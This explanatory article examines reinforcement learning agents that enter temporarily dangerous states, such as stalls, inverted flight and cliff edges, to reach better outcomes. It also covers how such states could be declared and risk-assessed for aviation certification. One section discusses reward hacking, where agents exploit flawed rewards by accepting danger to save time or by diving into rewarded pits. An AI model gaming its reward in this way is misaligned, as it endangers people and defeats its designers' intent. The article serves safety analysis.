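# Reinforcement learning that enters temporarily bad states to reach good ones, and how such behaviour is declared and risk-assessed

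## Background: rewards, hazards and certification

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for what follows. The program is trained to maximise its total reward over time, so it can learn to pass through a situation that people consider dangerous or undesirable when a better one tends to follow. This makes it harder to approve the program for work where even a brief dangerous situation can kill people.

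Aviation authorities teach human pilots to do something similar. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Airplane Flying Handbook* describes a twin-engine aeroplane leaving Aspen on a hot afternoon. The airfield lies at 7,820 feet and the ground rises ahead. The pilot keeps raising the nose to stay above it, the aeroplane slows, the climb stops and the stall horn sounds. At that low speed, overcoming drag takes all the power the engines can give, so the aeroplane can't climb even at full throttle. The pilot has to lower the nose, give up some altitude for speed, and climb again once the drag has fallen. The handbook calls this "not intuitive". The FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), guidance written mainly for airlines, adds that pilots must accept the loss of height, which at high altitude will probably be several thousand feet. If a terrain warning sounds while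 the crew is recovering from a stall near the ground, they must deal with the stall first.

A pilot who enters a temporarily bad state to reach a good one is following a procedure that other people worked out, wrote down and taught. A reinforcement learner may arrive at the same manoeuvre without such a procedure, and may also arrive at manoeuvres that no instructor would teach. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) partly answers when such a system may do this in air transport. It proposes that anyone seeking approval for the system should declare these states beforehand and assess their risk. The proposal comes from three researchers at Delft University of Technology, not from a regulator.

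### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually formalize the learner's problem as a Markov decision process. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrates it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office.

The *states* are the two charge levels of the robot's battery, high and low. The *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, to go back and recharge. The *agent* is the learning system that observes the state and picks the action. Everything else is the environment, including the robot's battery and motors.

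*Transitions* are the probabilities of reaching each possible next state after an action. A search that starts at high charge may leave the battery high or reduce it to low. A search that starts at low charge may drain the battery completely, and then someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it. The *reward* is one point per can and minus three for a rescue. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything from the past that still matters.

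A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, for instance "search when high, recharge when low". The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a can found now counts as 1, one found a step later as 0.9, and one found ten steps later as about 0.35. An agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to later rewards.

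The *value* of a state is the return expected from that state onwards under a given policy. Some illustrative numbers show how it works. Suppose a search brings in two cans on average, a search from high charge has an even chance of leaving the battery low, and γ is 0.9. Under the policy just mentioned,

value(low) = 0 + 0.9 × value(high)

value(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × value(high) + 0.5 × value(low)]

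The two equations give values of about 13.8 for high charge and 12.4 for low. The next step from low charge earns nothing, but the state is worth nearly as much because a good state follows it. An agent that chooses actions by value therefore has no reason to avoid a state just because its immediate reward is low.

The best policy depends on the rewards and transition probabilities, sometimes in ways a designer might not welcome. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning* is an interactive version of the example. Under its basic settings, the robot searches when its charge is high and recharges when it is low. With the transition probability changed to 0.9, searching becomes the best action in both states, so the robot looks for cans even on a nearly flat battery and risks needing a rescue. It was not instructed to take this risk, but at that probability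 the expected reward from searching outweighs the three-point penalty for being rescued.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to express what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may capture pieces and lose the game. The advice is sensible for chess, but in safety-critical work, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, how a system achieves its goal matters as much as the goal itself, and a reward designed this way leaves the method open.

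### Learning by trial and error

At the start, the agent has no useful estimates of value. It picks an action, observes the reward and the new state, adjusts its estimate for that action in the original state, and repeats the process. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate (*exploitation*). Occasionally it tries another action, in case its estimates are wrong (*exploration*).

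van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA memorandum, work through a toy case, the software of an automatic gearbox. Its state consists of road speed, engine speed and current gear, and it can shift up, shift down or stay put. It earns a large reward for reaching 30 metres per second, divided by the time it took, and a large penalty for anything that would break the gearbox. With a small probability, ε, it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the best action it knows. The random actions are how it discovers better ways to drive. They are also exactly what a safety engineer does not want from a gearbox on a motorway, and van Wesel and Goodloe regard this conflict between safety and exploration as inherent to the method.

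Engineers often train the agent in a simulator, where its mistakes damage no real equipment. But the agent then learns what works in the simulator, which may not match the real world. If the real aircraft responds more slowly than the simulated one, or meets weather that the simulator never produced, actions that were optimal in training may be poor in service. Training in the field avoids this mismatch, but the agent then makes its mistakes on real equipment.

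Once the system goes into service, developers can either freeze its policy or let it keep learning. If a frozen policy always takes the action it rates highest, the same input always produces the same output. An examiner can then study it like any other fixed piece of software. An agent that keeps learning can adapt to conditions that its training missed, but conventional verification assumes a fixed algorithm, as van Wesel and Goodloe explain. Further learning changes the system that the examiner checked, so the remaining option is to check it while it runs.

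Researchers call these options "offline" and "online", but they use the terms inconsistently. Van Wesel and Goodloe call learning offline if it happens during development and online if it happens after deployment. Ribeiro and colleagues call training offline when the agent learns from recorded data, and online when it interacts with an environment, which may be simulated. An agent that learned in a simulator and then stopped learning is therefore offline in the first paper and online in the second. The terms "frozen" and "still learning" are less ambiguous.

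### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm. *Harm* is the injury, death or damage itself. *Risk* combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. An aeroplane flying slowly towards rising ground is in a hazardous condition, and hitting the ground is the harm. The risk depends on how many people are on board and how often aeroplanes in that position crash. Two states that look equally hazardous can carry very different risks if only one has a reliable way out.

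Machine-learning researchers use "risk" more loosely. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk in that literature. Earlier work had represented risk as loss, or as variance in the reward. If risk means variance, a policy whose return varies a great deal is risky even if nobody could get hurt, and a policy that reliably flies within ten feet of a ridge is low-risk because its return is very steady.

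### What counts as a temporary bad state

A *temporary bad state* is a state that people consider dangerous or undesirable, but that the policy enters because it expects a better state afterwards. The classification comes from requirements, operating rules or engineering judgement, and the reward may or may not reflect it. The FAA's stall guidance uses a similar term, "undesired aircraft state", for a condition that reduces safety margins unacceptably, including low-energy situations. Here, "expects" means that the learned estimate of return is higher through the bad state than by any other route.

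Several other things look much like it.

A *fatal state* is one from which recovery is impossible. The FAA's handbook describes a critical altitude below which the aeroplane will hit the ground whatever the pilot does. Lowering the nose produces a temporary bad state above that altitude and a crash below it. The two can look identical on the instruments for a second or two, and the critical altitude varies with the aeroplane and the conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues would bar fatal and nearly fatal states outright in safety-critical applications, but they do not define "nearly fatal".

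An *illegal action* is one that the requirements forbid in a given state, whatever it leads to. For example, a gearbox must not shift down from first gear, even if the shift would do no damage. Badness is a property of states rather than actions, so a legal action, such as lowering an aircraft's nose, can lead to a bad state.

A *random exploratory move* can also take the agent to a bad state, but the agent is then sampling rather than acting on an estimate that going there is worthwhile. If the developers freeze the policy and switch exploration off, these moves stop, and any bad states still on the agent's route are there because of the policy.

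The *plain mistake* is harder to distinguish from a sound detour. The learned estimate is wrong, perhaps because the agent rarely visited that part of the problem in training, and the better state never arrives. In both cases the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, so a record of which action the policy takes in each state is not enough to tell them apart. Someone also has to trace the actions to the states they lead to.

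An agent's own measure of utility is a poor guide to danger here, as the definitions of risk from Villalobos-Arias and colleagues show. They distinguish the risk that chance makes a chosen action turn out badly, the risk that the policy picked a worse action than it could have, and the risk of reaching something undesirable while exploring. All three depend on utility, which for a transition between states is the immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Under the first two definitions, a transition counts as a risk only if some alternative had a higher utility. Suppose a problem has been thoroughly explored and involves no chance, and the best policy passes through a dangerous state. The first two definitions don't cover that state, because the later gain makes up for the danger and no alternative has a higher utility, and the third doesn't apply because nothing is left to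 explore. A passenger might still consider the state dangerous, but that judgement requires a standard from outside the reward.

### Certification

In certification, an authority examines the evidence for a system and grants or refuses approval to use it. The *applicant*, typically the company that built the system, seeks approval and must produce the evidence. The *certifier* is the authority that decides, such as the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in civil aviation.

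The certifier has to decide before the system carries passengers, and so can only approve behaviour that somebody already knows about. Aviation engineers work within this limit. According to van Wesel and Goodloe, designers of safety-critical systems work conservatively to make the system behave predictably, and often restrict it to predictable surroundings. Trained people handle whatever falls outside those bounds, so replacing them with software leaves a gap. Testing alone does not fill it, since tests can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain.

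A learned policy fits this arrangement badly. If the problem is small enough to store as a table, like the can-collecting robot's, the applicant can list every state with its action for the certifier to read. The more promising aviation applications use neural networks over a practically unlimited range of states, so the applicant can't list them all. A descent towards terrain might then be a sound recovery or a fault, and the certifier needs to know about such behaviour before an accident happens.

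Ribeiro and colleagues at Delft therefore write that where a policy might choose to enter temporarily bad states to reach good ones, those states "must be pre-declared and their risk assessed". This requirement has no legal force. When they presented the paper at an aerospace conference in January 2024, they reported that regulators had not yet set specific guidelines for certifying reinforcement learning in aviation. They described their framework as an initial one that they hoped to develop with those regulators.

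## Why a reward-maximising learner accepts a bad state

An applicant can declare a temporary bad state only after working out that the agent will choose it. For a simple detour, that choice depends on a few numbers, most of which the designer sets: the rewards, the discount factor and the penalty for an accident.

### How value flows backwards

The *Bellman equation* relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For an agent that always picks the best action, it is

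value(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × value(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and Σ sums over all possible next states. A state is worth the expected reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The equation has no separate term for danger, so a danger affects the choice only if it shows up in the rewards or the transition probabilities.

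Take an agent with two options. It can settle for a safe alternative worth 5, or it can cross a hazardous stretch of three steps, each costing 1, to reach a state worth 10. Once it has started, it can't turn back. With γ at 0.95, the values work out from the far end:

before the third step: −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.50

before the second step: −1 + 0.95 × 8.50 = 7.08

before the first step: −1 + 0.95 × 7.08 = 5.72

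Going in is worth 5.72 and staying out is worth 5, so the agent goes in.

A learner doesn't start with these figures. *Q-learning*, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time. In this example, α is 1, the estimates for the three steps of the crossing start at zero, and the agent already has the correct values for the safe alternative and the far state. After one crossing, the third step has its correct value of 8.50, but the first step is at −1 because the estimate for the second step was still zero. After two crossings, the second step is at 7.08 and the first has fallen to −1.95. The first step rises to 5.72 on the third crossing. The estimated value of entering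 therefore falls before it rises, and until the third crossing is complete, the agent enters only when a random exploratory move takes it there.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, describes a teaching tool that shows this process on a 25-cell grid. After the agent first reaches the goal, value spreads back towards the start by one cell per visit. With the discount factor at zero, only the cells next to the goal gain value.

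### When a detour pays

In general, let the hazardous stretch take k steps at a cost of c each, let the state beyond it be worth G, and let the alternative be worth V. The costs fall at steps 0 to k − 1 and G counts from step k. The agent takes the detour if

γᵏG − c(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) > V

With c = 1, k = 3, G = 10 and V = 5, the left side at a discount factor of 0.95 is 8.57 − 2.85 = 5.72, which is more than V, so the agent accepts the bad state. At 0.90 it is 7.29 − 2.71 = 4.58, which is less than V, so the agent refuses. The agent's choice changes near 0.92, although the hazard is the same above and below that value.

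Part of this effect comes from the delay alone. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives an exact threshold for a related problem where an agent can stay with a small reward or travel n steps to a larger one, with no penalty on the way. The agent travels once the discount factor reaches the nth root of the ratio of the smaller reward to the larger. For a reward twice as large and three steps away, that threshold is about 0.79. The penalties during the crossing raise it to 0.92.

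In any problem with finitely many states and actions, such switches divide the range of discount factors from 0 up to 1 into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates this classical result. Adjusting the discount factor within one segment leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while a smaller adjustment across a boundary can add or remove a detour. A designer also cannot test two settings and assume that everything between them behaves the same way. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that a policy can be optimal at one discount factor, stop being optimal at a higher one, and become optimal again at a still higher one.

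The length of a time step also matters, because the discount applies once per step. If engineers run the same controller at twice the rate and leave the discount factor at 0.95, the crossing takes six steps with a penalty of 0.5 each. The total penalty before discounting is unchanged, but the detour is now worth only 4.70, and the agent no longer takes it.

Researchers often leave such details out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. For the other nine, the reviewers had to write to the researchers, so a certifier with only the published papers could not have repeated the calculation above.

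### The price of an accident

So far the hazardous steps have a cost but never go wrong. Now suppose that each one carries a 1% chance of an accident, which ends the episode, and that the designer charges the agent D for it on top of the cost of the step. The agent reaches the next step with probability 0.99, so later rewards shrink by 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 per step instead of 0.95. Each step costs 1 + 0.01D on average. The detour is then worth

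0.9405³ × 10 − (1 + 0.01D) × (1 + 0.9405 + 0.9405²) ≈ 5.49 − 0.028D

and the agent still crosses while D is below about 17.5.

The chance of an accident somewhere on the crossing is about 3%, whatever the accident penalty D is. The agent crosses when D is 17 but not when it is 18. Its choice depends on the chance of an accident multiplied by a penalty that a person set, whereas a certifier would look at that chance and the number of people on board. If D is zero, the agent loses only the rest of the episode in an accident, which lowers the value of the detour by about 0.23.

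The agent will cross only if the accident penalty is below a limit, and that limit of 17.5 also depends on the other numbers. If the designer rates the far state at 11 instead of 10, the limit rises to about 47. If the far state stays at 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, the limit is about 50. Neither change alters the accident penalty itself or the accident rate.

Designers usually set the penalty for a bad state by judgement. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues note that researchers often leave it to domain experts to find the right reward values. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, describes the simplest version as a negative reward for a collision and zero otherwise. Some designers vary the penalty with who or what the car hits, or with its speed at the time. According to the same review, the road-vehicle safety standards, including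 ISO 26262, don't define safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward. The designer still has to settle on a definition, because the reward function implicitly defines all the objectives, including safety, according to *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts a hazard-analysis method to reinforcement learning systems.

Knox and colleagues ran a similar calculation in the other direction. They took the rewards in published driving papers and worked out how many crashes each would tolerate. They compared a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked than drive it into a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions that they could evaluate gave the crash the higher score. They then looked for the success rate p at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

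return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

None of the nine required safer driving than the reviewers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest would have allowed a crash rate 2,000 times that teenager's. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road standards don't apply, and the calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Neither caveat seems likely to account for so large a gap.

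Even with a well-chosen penalty, the value of the detour is an average over many crossings, of which about 97 in 100 succeed and 3 end in an accident. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) covers problems where such an average doesn't describe a single agent's long-run experience. In its example, a robot on a slower, safe route can operate indefinitely and collects more reward in the end. In the crossing example, an operator who crosses 100 times has about a 95% chance of at least one accident. A learner in training can start a new episode after each accident, which an airline can't do.

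### Why a learner may miss a good detour

All of this describes the best policy for a given reward, but actual learners often settle on a different one, partly because they don't explore enough. In the example above, the agent had to make three crossings before going in looked worthwhile. If it picks between its two options with equal probability 10% of the time, and otherwise takes the one that looks better, it goes in on about one visit in 20. Three crossings then take about 60 visits on average, and more with a learning rate below 1. If the agent could also turn back halfway, it would need to make several unpromising moves in a row to get across.

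*Go-Explore* (2019) distinguishes *sparse* rewards, which the agent seldom receives, from *deceptive* rewards, which mislead it about the overall goal. A worthwhile detour is deceptive because the agent meets a penalty first. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) reports a test of such deception using the game DeceptiCoins. One path offers gold coins straight away, another has more coins further off, and the player can't change paths after choosing. A deep reinforcement learner, which uses a neural network, soon found the better path on two very small levels, though the second took several times longer. A third level was too hard for it.

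More random exploration during training helps a learner find better policies, up to a point. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports tests across the full range of exploration rates, with 100 runs at each. At low rates, the learner often got stuck in a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves even though a better one exists. High rates made learning unstable, and rates of 0.1 to 0.4 worked best on that problem.

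The agent may also go through the detour and fail to learn from it, because it has to connect an action with consequences that arrive much later. Researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most real decision problems give feedback that is noisy, delayed and almost uninformative about causes. If a descent leads to a reward 200 steps later, after gusts, other traffic and 199 further actions, the agent may need many descents to learn that the first action mattered.

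A heavy accident penalty can have the same effect. A car that drives badly early in training may learn, correctly, that it shouldn't drive, and then it gets no practice and doesn't improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better.

If a policy never enters a bad state, a certifier therefore has only weak evidence about the reward it was trained on. The agent may not have found the detour through that state yet, and could learn it with more training on the same reward.

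### Why a learner may take a bad one

A learner can also make the opposite error, entering a bad state because it overestimates the reward that follows. Q-learning updates each estimate using the highest estimate available in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 5, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the largest will typically be about 6.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) includes a proof that estimation errors from any source can push values above the true optimum.

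These errors spread as genuine value does, moving backwards through the episode, and they accumulate as learning goes on, according to *Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023). An inflated estimate beyond a hazardous stretch can therefore make the stretch look worth entering. Further visits would normally correct the estimate, so the danger is greatest where the agent seldom goes. Jueng found errors concentrated in rarely visited cells of the 25-cell grid even after 50,000 episodes. *Double Q-learning* reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to pick the best next action and another to value it. The version that most people use with neural networks only partly removes the bias, according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025).

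A simulator that understates the risk of an accident has a similar effect, and here more training doesn't help, because even an agent that has learned the simulator perfectly will misjudge the real aircraft. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 50 for an accident, and the simulator gives each hazardous step a 0.1% chance of one when the true figure is 1%. In the simulator the detour is worth 5.56, so the agent learns to take it. In the real aircraft it is worth 4.08, well below the safe alternative.

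Simulator errors make the chosen policy's score too high on average, even when simulators are too harsh as often as too kind. Training looks for the policy with the highest score in simulation, so it favours policies that happen to benefit from the errors. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls this *simulation optimisation bias* and warns that the resulting behaviour can damage a robot. Its remedy is to vary physical properties such as mass and friction during training, estimate how far the policy has over-fitted to the variations it has seen, and stop only when that estimate is low enough. Policies trained this way worked on two real balancing machines without further training, which is encouraging, but balancing a ball on a plate is very different from flying an airliner in bad weather.

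A detour can also stop being the best choice after deployment, for example if the safe alternative improves from 5 to 6 while crossing still yields 5.72. A policy that always crosses produces no data about the alternative. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) explains that the operator can detect a change in the results of actions the policy doesn't take only by departing from the policy, and gives up the policy's reward during the departure whether or not anything has changed.

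### Is the behaviour a fault?

If the reward is correct, a learner is right to accept a bad state that leads to a better overall result. An agent that refuses a detour worth 5.72 in favour of an alternative worth 5 makes a mistake, like a pilot who won't lower the nose of a stalling aeroplane. Banning the bad state would force the agent to make that mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that prohibiting bad states penalises exploration and may leave the agent with worse actions. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, go further and argue that excessive safety constraints might, under certain conditions, reduce overall safety. They also argue that a reward that is too liberal could increase the danger significantly.

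This reasoning makes a large assumption, which is that the reward is correct. The 10 points on the far side of the hazard might stand for getting clear of rising ground or for saving ten minutes, and the agent's calculation is the same either way. Most passengers would accept a short spell of danger to escape a greater one, but would object to the same danger if it only saved time. Knox and colleagues make a similar point that a reward counting both fuel and collisions could in principle discourage a car from accelerating out of trouble, but with correct weights the fuel would hardly affect how often it crashes. So if an agent enters a dangerous state to save a little time, the designer has most likely set the penalty for danger too low. Researchers often call this *reward hacking*, a term that Knox and colleagues consider unfair to the agent because it has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

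Watching the agent isn't enough to tell a flawed reward from flawed learning. Jueng shows this by editing the reward for falling into a pit, which is normally −10, on a grid where the goal pays 10. With the pit at +5, the agent dives into pits even though the best policy under that reward still goes to the goal: from the start, the goal is worth 6.38 and the nearest pit about 4.0. The agent hasn't explored enough, and more training would fix the problem. With the pit at +20, the agent behaves the same way, but diving in is now the best policy, so somebody has to change the reward.

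To tell the two cases apart, Jueng computed the best policy exactly and compared the agent with it. This is easy with 25 cells, but backgammon, with about 10²⁰ positions, is far too large for exact computation, and so is any realistic model of flight.

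## Where the behaviour occurs

The same calculation can make a toy car reverse away from its goal or turn an aeroplane upside down. The temporary state can be bad in very different ways, and the consequences of stopping halfway also differ greatly. Sometimes the agent only loses progress towards its goal. Sometimes it temporarily has less room for error, and in the worst cases somebody suffers even if everything goes to plan.

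### Bad only as a measure of progress

In the mountain car problem, a standard exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook, an underpowered car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill ahead. The slope is too steep for the engine, even at full throttle. The car has to reverse up the opposite slope first and use the run down to gain speed. At each time step its velocity changes by

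0.001 × throttle − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

where the throttle is 1, 0 or −1. The lowest point of the valley is at about −0.52 and the goal is at 0.5. Climbing from one to the other takes about 0.00166 units of energy, and the engine can supply only about 0.00102 over that distance. A car that starts from rest at the lowest point and drives straight at the goal gets little more than a quarter of the way before it rolls back. To reach the top in a single run, it must first back up to about −0.83. From the middle of its starting range, that takes about 40 steps.

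The bad state here is being further from the goal, which is bad only if progress is measured by distance. The reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top, whether it moves backwards or forwards. If the agent abandons the reversal halfway, the car rolls back into the valley and has lost some time. Adding a bonus for getting closer to the goal would discourage the reversal and could make the problem harder.

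The car still has to discover the manoeuvre. In the textbook's version, all the value estimates start at zero, which is optimistic because every true value is negative. States the car has visited therefore look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries new ones even without random exploration. In the run that Sutton and Barto illustrate, the car was still in its first episode after rocking back and forth for 428 steps.

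The pendulum swing-up is a similar problem, in which a motor has to bring a hanging pendulum upright. *Global Navigation Using Predictable and Slow Feature Analysis in Multiroom Environments* (2018) explains that the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so it has to swing it back and forth. In the version in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024), the maximum torque is one-sixth of that needed to lift the pendulum from horizontal. If there is no friction and the motor always pushes in the direction of travel, successive swings reach about 19°, 39°, 61°, 87° and 125° from the hanging position, on alternate sides, and the sixth goes over the top. On the way, the pendulum passes back through its lowest point, the furthest it can be from the goal, five times.

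If the motor stops early, the pendulum falls back and the energy is wasted. The pendulum can also gather enough energy but then keep spinning indefinitely, as happened with many of the control programs in the 2024 work, which searched for them using a language model rather than reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning for port-Hamiltonian systems* (2012) describes tests of a reinforcement learner in simulation and on a real pendulum about 4 centimetres long. Endless spinning hurts nobody on a laboratory bench. The equations are much the same for a crane swinging a heavy load, but a failure there could injure people.

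### Bad as a thinner margin

Cliff walking, also from the textbook, adds a cliff along the bottom edge of a grid, between the start and the goal in the two corners. Each move gives a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. On the standard grid, 12 cells wide and 4 high, the shortest route runs beside the cliff and takes 13 moves. A route one row further away takes 15, and the top row takes 17.

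Q-learning learns the route along the edge. *SARSA*, a closely related method, learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning updates each estimate with the best action available in the next state, whereas SARSA uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes there:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In the textbook's experiment, both agents choose at random 10% of the time. SARSA's estimates include the results of those random moves, so cells beside the cliff get low values. Q-learning's estimates are calculated as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step onwards, which it doesn't do during training. On the edge route, 11 of the moves start next to the cliff, and each carries a 2.5% chance of a random step over it, so about a quarter of attempts end in a fall. Q-learning therefore collects less reward than SARSA during training, even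 though it has learned the better route for an agent that never moves at random.

Once the developers switch exploration off, the agent on the edge route doesn't fall. It makes about 11 moves beside the cliff to save two, and stopping there does it no harm. Those cells are dangerous only if something else can push it over. If a gust had about a 0.2% chance of doing so on each move, the expected penalty for falling would cancel out the two moves saved. Q-learning also tends to find a route further from the edge first and then improve it into one beside the cliff, so more training can leave the agent with less margin.

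#### Recovering an aircraft

An *upset* is an unintended departure from normal flight. By one common definition, the nose is more than 25° up or more than 10° down, or the wings are banked by more than 45°. Recovery therefore starts in a bad state, and it may take the aircraft through a second one before normal flight resumes. In a stall, the second bad state is the descent. A pilot who ends the descent too soon by pulling the nose up can stall again with less height left.

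Researchers have used reinforcement learning for aircraft recovery since the 1990s. In *Automated Aircraft Recovery via Reinforcement Learning* (1997), Monaco, Ward and Barto trained a simulated high-agility aircraft to return to straight and level flight in minimum time, within the physical limits of the aircraft and its pilot. Their first experiments covered only pitch.

A more recent agent learned to use a bad state that its designers hadn't asked for. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system for the Hürjet, a jet trainer made by the researchers' employer, Turkish Aerospace. When the pilot switches it on, the agent moves the elevator and ailerons until the wings are level and the flight path is horizontal. An early version lowered the nose and levelled the wings at the same time. When the nose was high,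 this often subjected the pilot to negative g, which pushes the body up against the straps and forces blood towards the head. The researchers therefore ended the training episode whenever the load fell below −2 g.

The retrained agent took a different route out of a nose-high upset. It flew the aircraft upside down while it brought the flight path back towards the horizon, which avoids negative g, and then rolled upright. Demir and colleagues give results for two simulated cases:

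| Start | Wings level: agent | Wings level: conventional controller | Flight path level: agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° climb, 100° bank | about 6 s | about 8 s | about 8 s |
| 60° climb, 30° bank | about 8 s | about 12 s | about 10 s |

The conventional controller didn't fully level the flight path in either case, and it exposed the pilot to negative g. In the second case, the agent deliberately turned the aircraft over from a position much nearer to upright than to inverted. The inverted phase lasted at most about 6 seconds in the first case and 8 in the second, where Demir and colleagues describe it as shorter. If the pilot switched the system off during this phase, the aircraft would be upside down with its nose still high, which is arguably harder to handle than the original upset.

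The reward goes some way towards explaining the manoeuvre. The flight path accounts for three-quarters of the positive score and the roll angle for one-quarter. The roll error also levels off as it grows:

error = (e / 0.157) / (1 + e / 0.157)

where e is the difference from wings level. With e in radians, the error is 0.91 at a 90° bank and 0.95 fully inverted. Multiplied by the weight of one-quarter, that is a difference of about 0.01 per step, when a perfect step scores 1. An aircraft already on its side therefore loses almost nothing by going the rest of the way over. Demir and colleagues also describe the final reward in two ways. In one, the roll angle counts only after the flight path has recovered, and in the other they have dropped that arrangement because it didn't help. If it was still there, the designers had partly built the inverted phase in themselves.

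This measurement of what happens during a recovery is useful but limited. The experts who judged the agent's behaviour better than the conventional controller's worked for the same company. The results include times and g forces but not height, so readers can't tell how low the aircraft could safely begin the manoeuvre.

Height matters even more in a flat spin, where a stalled aircraft rotates in a nearly level attitude and drops. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) trained an agent to recover a simulated F-18 research aircraft from one. The aircraft starts at about 208 feet per second on a downward path 4° from vertical, and spins for 30 seconds before the agent takes over. If it keeps that rate of descent, it loses about 6,200 feet before the recovery begins.

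The agent learned to stop the rotation and bring the angle between the wing and the airflow, the *angle of attack*, to its target. But neither its observation nor its reward includes altitude. All else being equal, it will therefore choose the same actions at 3,000 feet as at 30,000, although the lower aircraft may not have room to complete them. Adding altitude to the reward might not be enough either. Sayyed and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 with steps of a hundredth of a second, so a reward five seconds away counts for less than 1% of its full value. Height that the aircraft will need ten seconds later would therefore have little effect on the agent's choices.

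*Optimal Stall Recovery via Deep Reinforcement Learning for a General Aviation Aircraft* trains a policy to lose as little total height as possible during recovery. Published figures more often describe how a recovery ends. Demir and colleagues mention an earlier stall-recovery system that took 70 to 300 seconds on average, depending on altitude. It achieved an acceptable recovery in 85% of its 105 simulated stalls, and its developers left reducing the loss of height for later work. A certifier would need to know the greatest loss of height among the successful recoveries, which a success rate doesn't give.

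An agent may also be unable to leave a bad state. In a *deep stall*, an aircraft's angle of attack tends to stay high and the elevator loses much of its effect. *Application of reinforcement learning in deep stall recovery* describes how this limits ordinary reinforcement learning, and how researchers used an analysis of the aircraft's dynamics to design the reward. An agent that enters a stall for a later benefit relies on being able to recover. Researchers have trained agents in simulation to stall an aircraft deliberately during a rapid manoeuvre and then return it to normal flight.

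Training an agent to avoid the bad state altogether can be hard. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a drone whose designers wanted it to avoid stalls rather than recover from them. They ended the training episode whenever the angle of attack exceeded 25°, but many episodes ended this way and the agent still didn't learn to stay below the limit. They then added a penalty for each time step above a threshold. Ending the episode did work for Demir and colleagues' g limit, possibly because their agent collects a positive score at most steps and so loses a lot of score when an episode ends early.

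#### Keeping aircraft apart

Air traffic controllers typically keep aircraft in cruise at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They call a predicted breach of these distances a *conflict*. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) describes reinforcement learning as a promising way to help controllers prevent close encounters and reduce delays. But a manoeuvre that resolves one conflict can create another, and an agent may choose it because the second conflict is brief.

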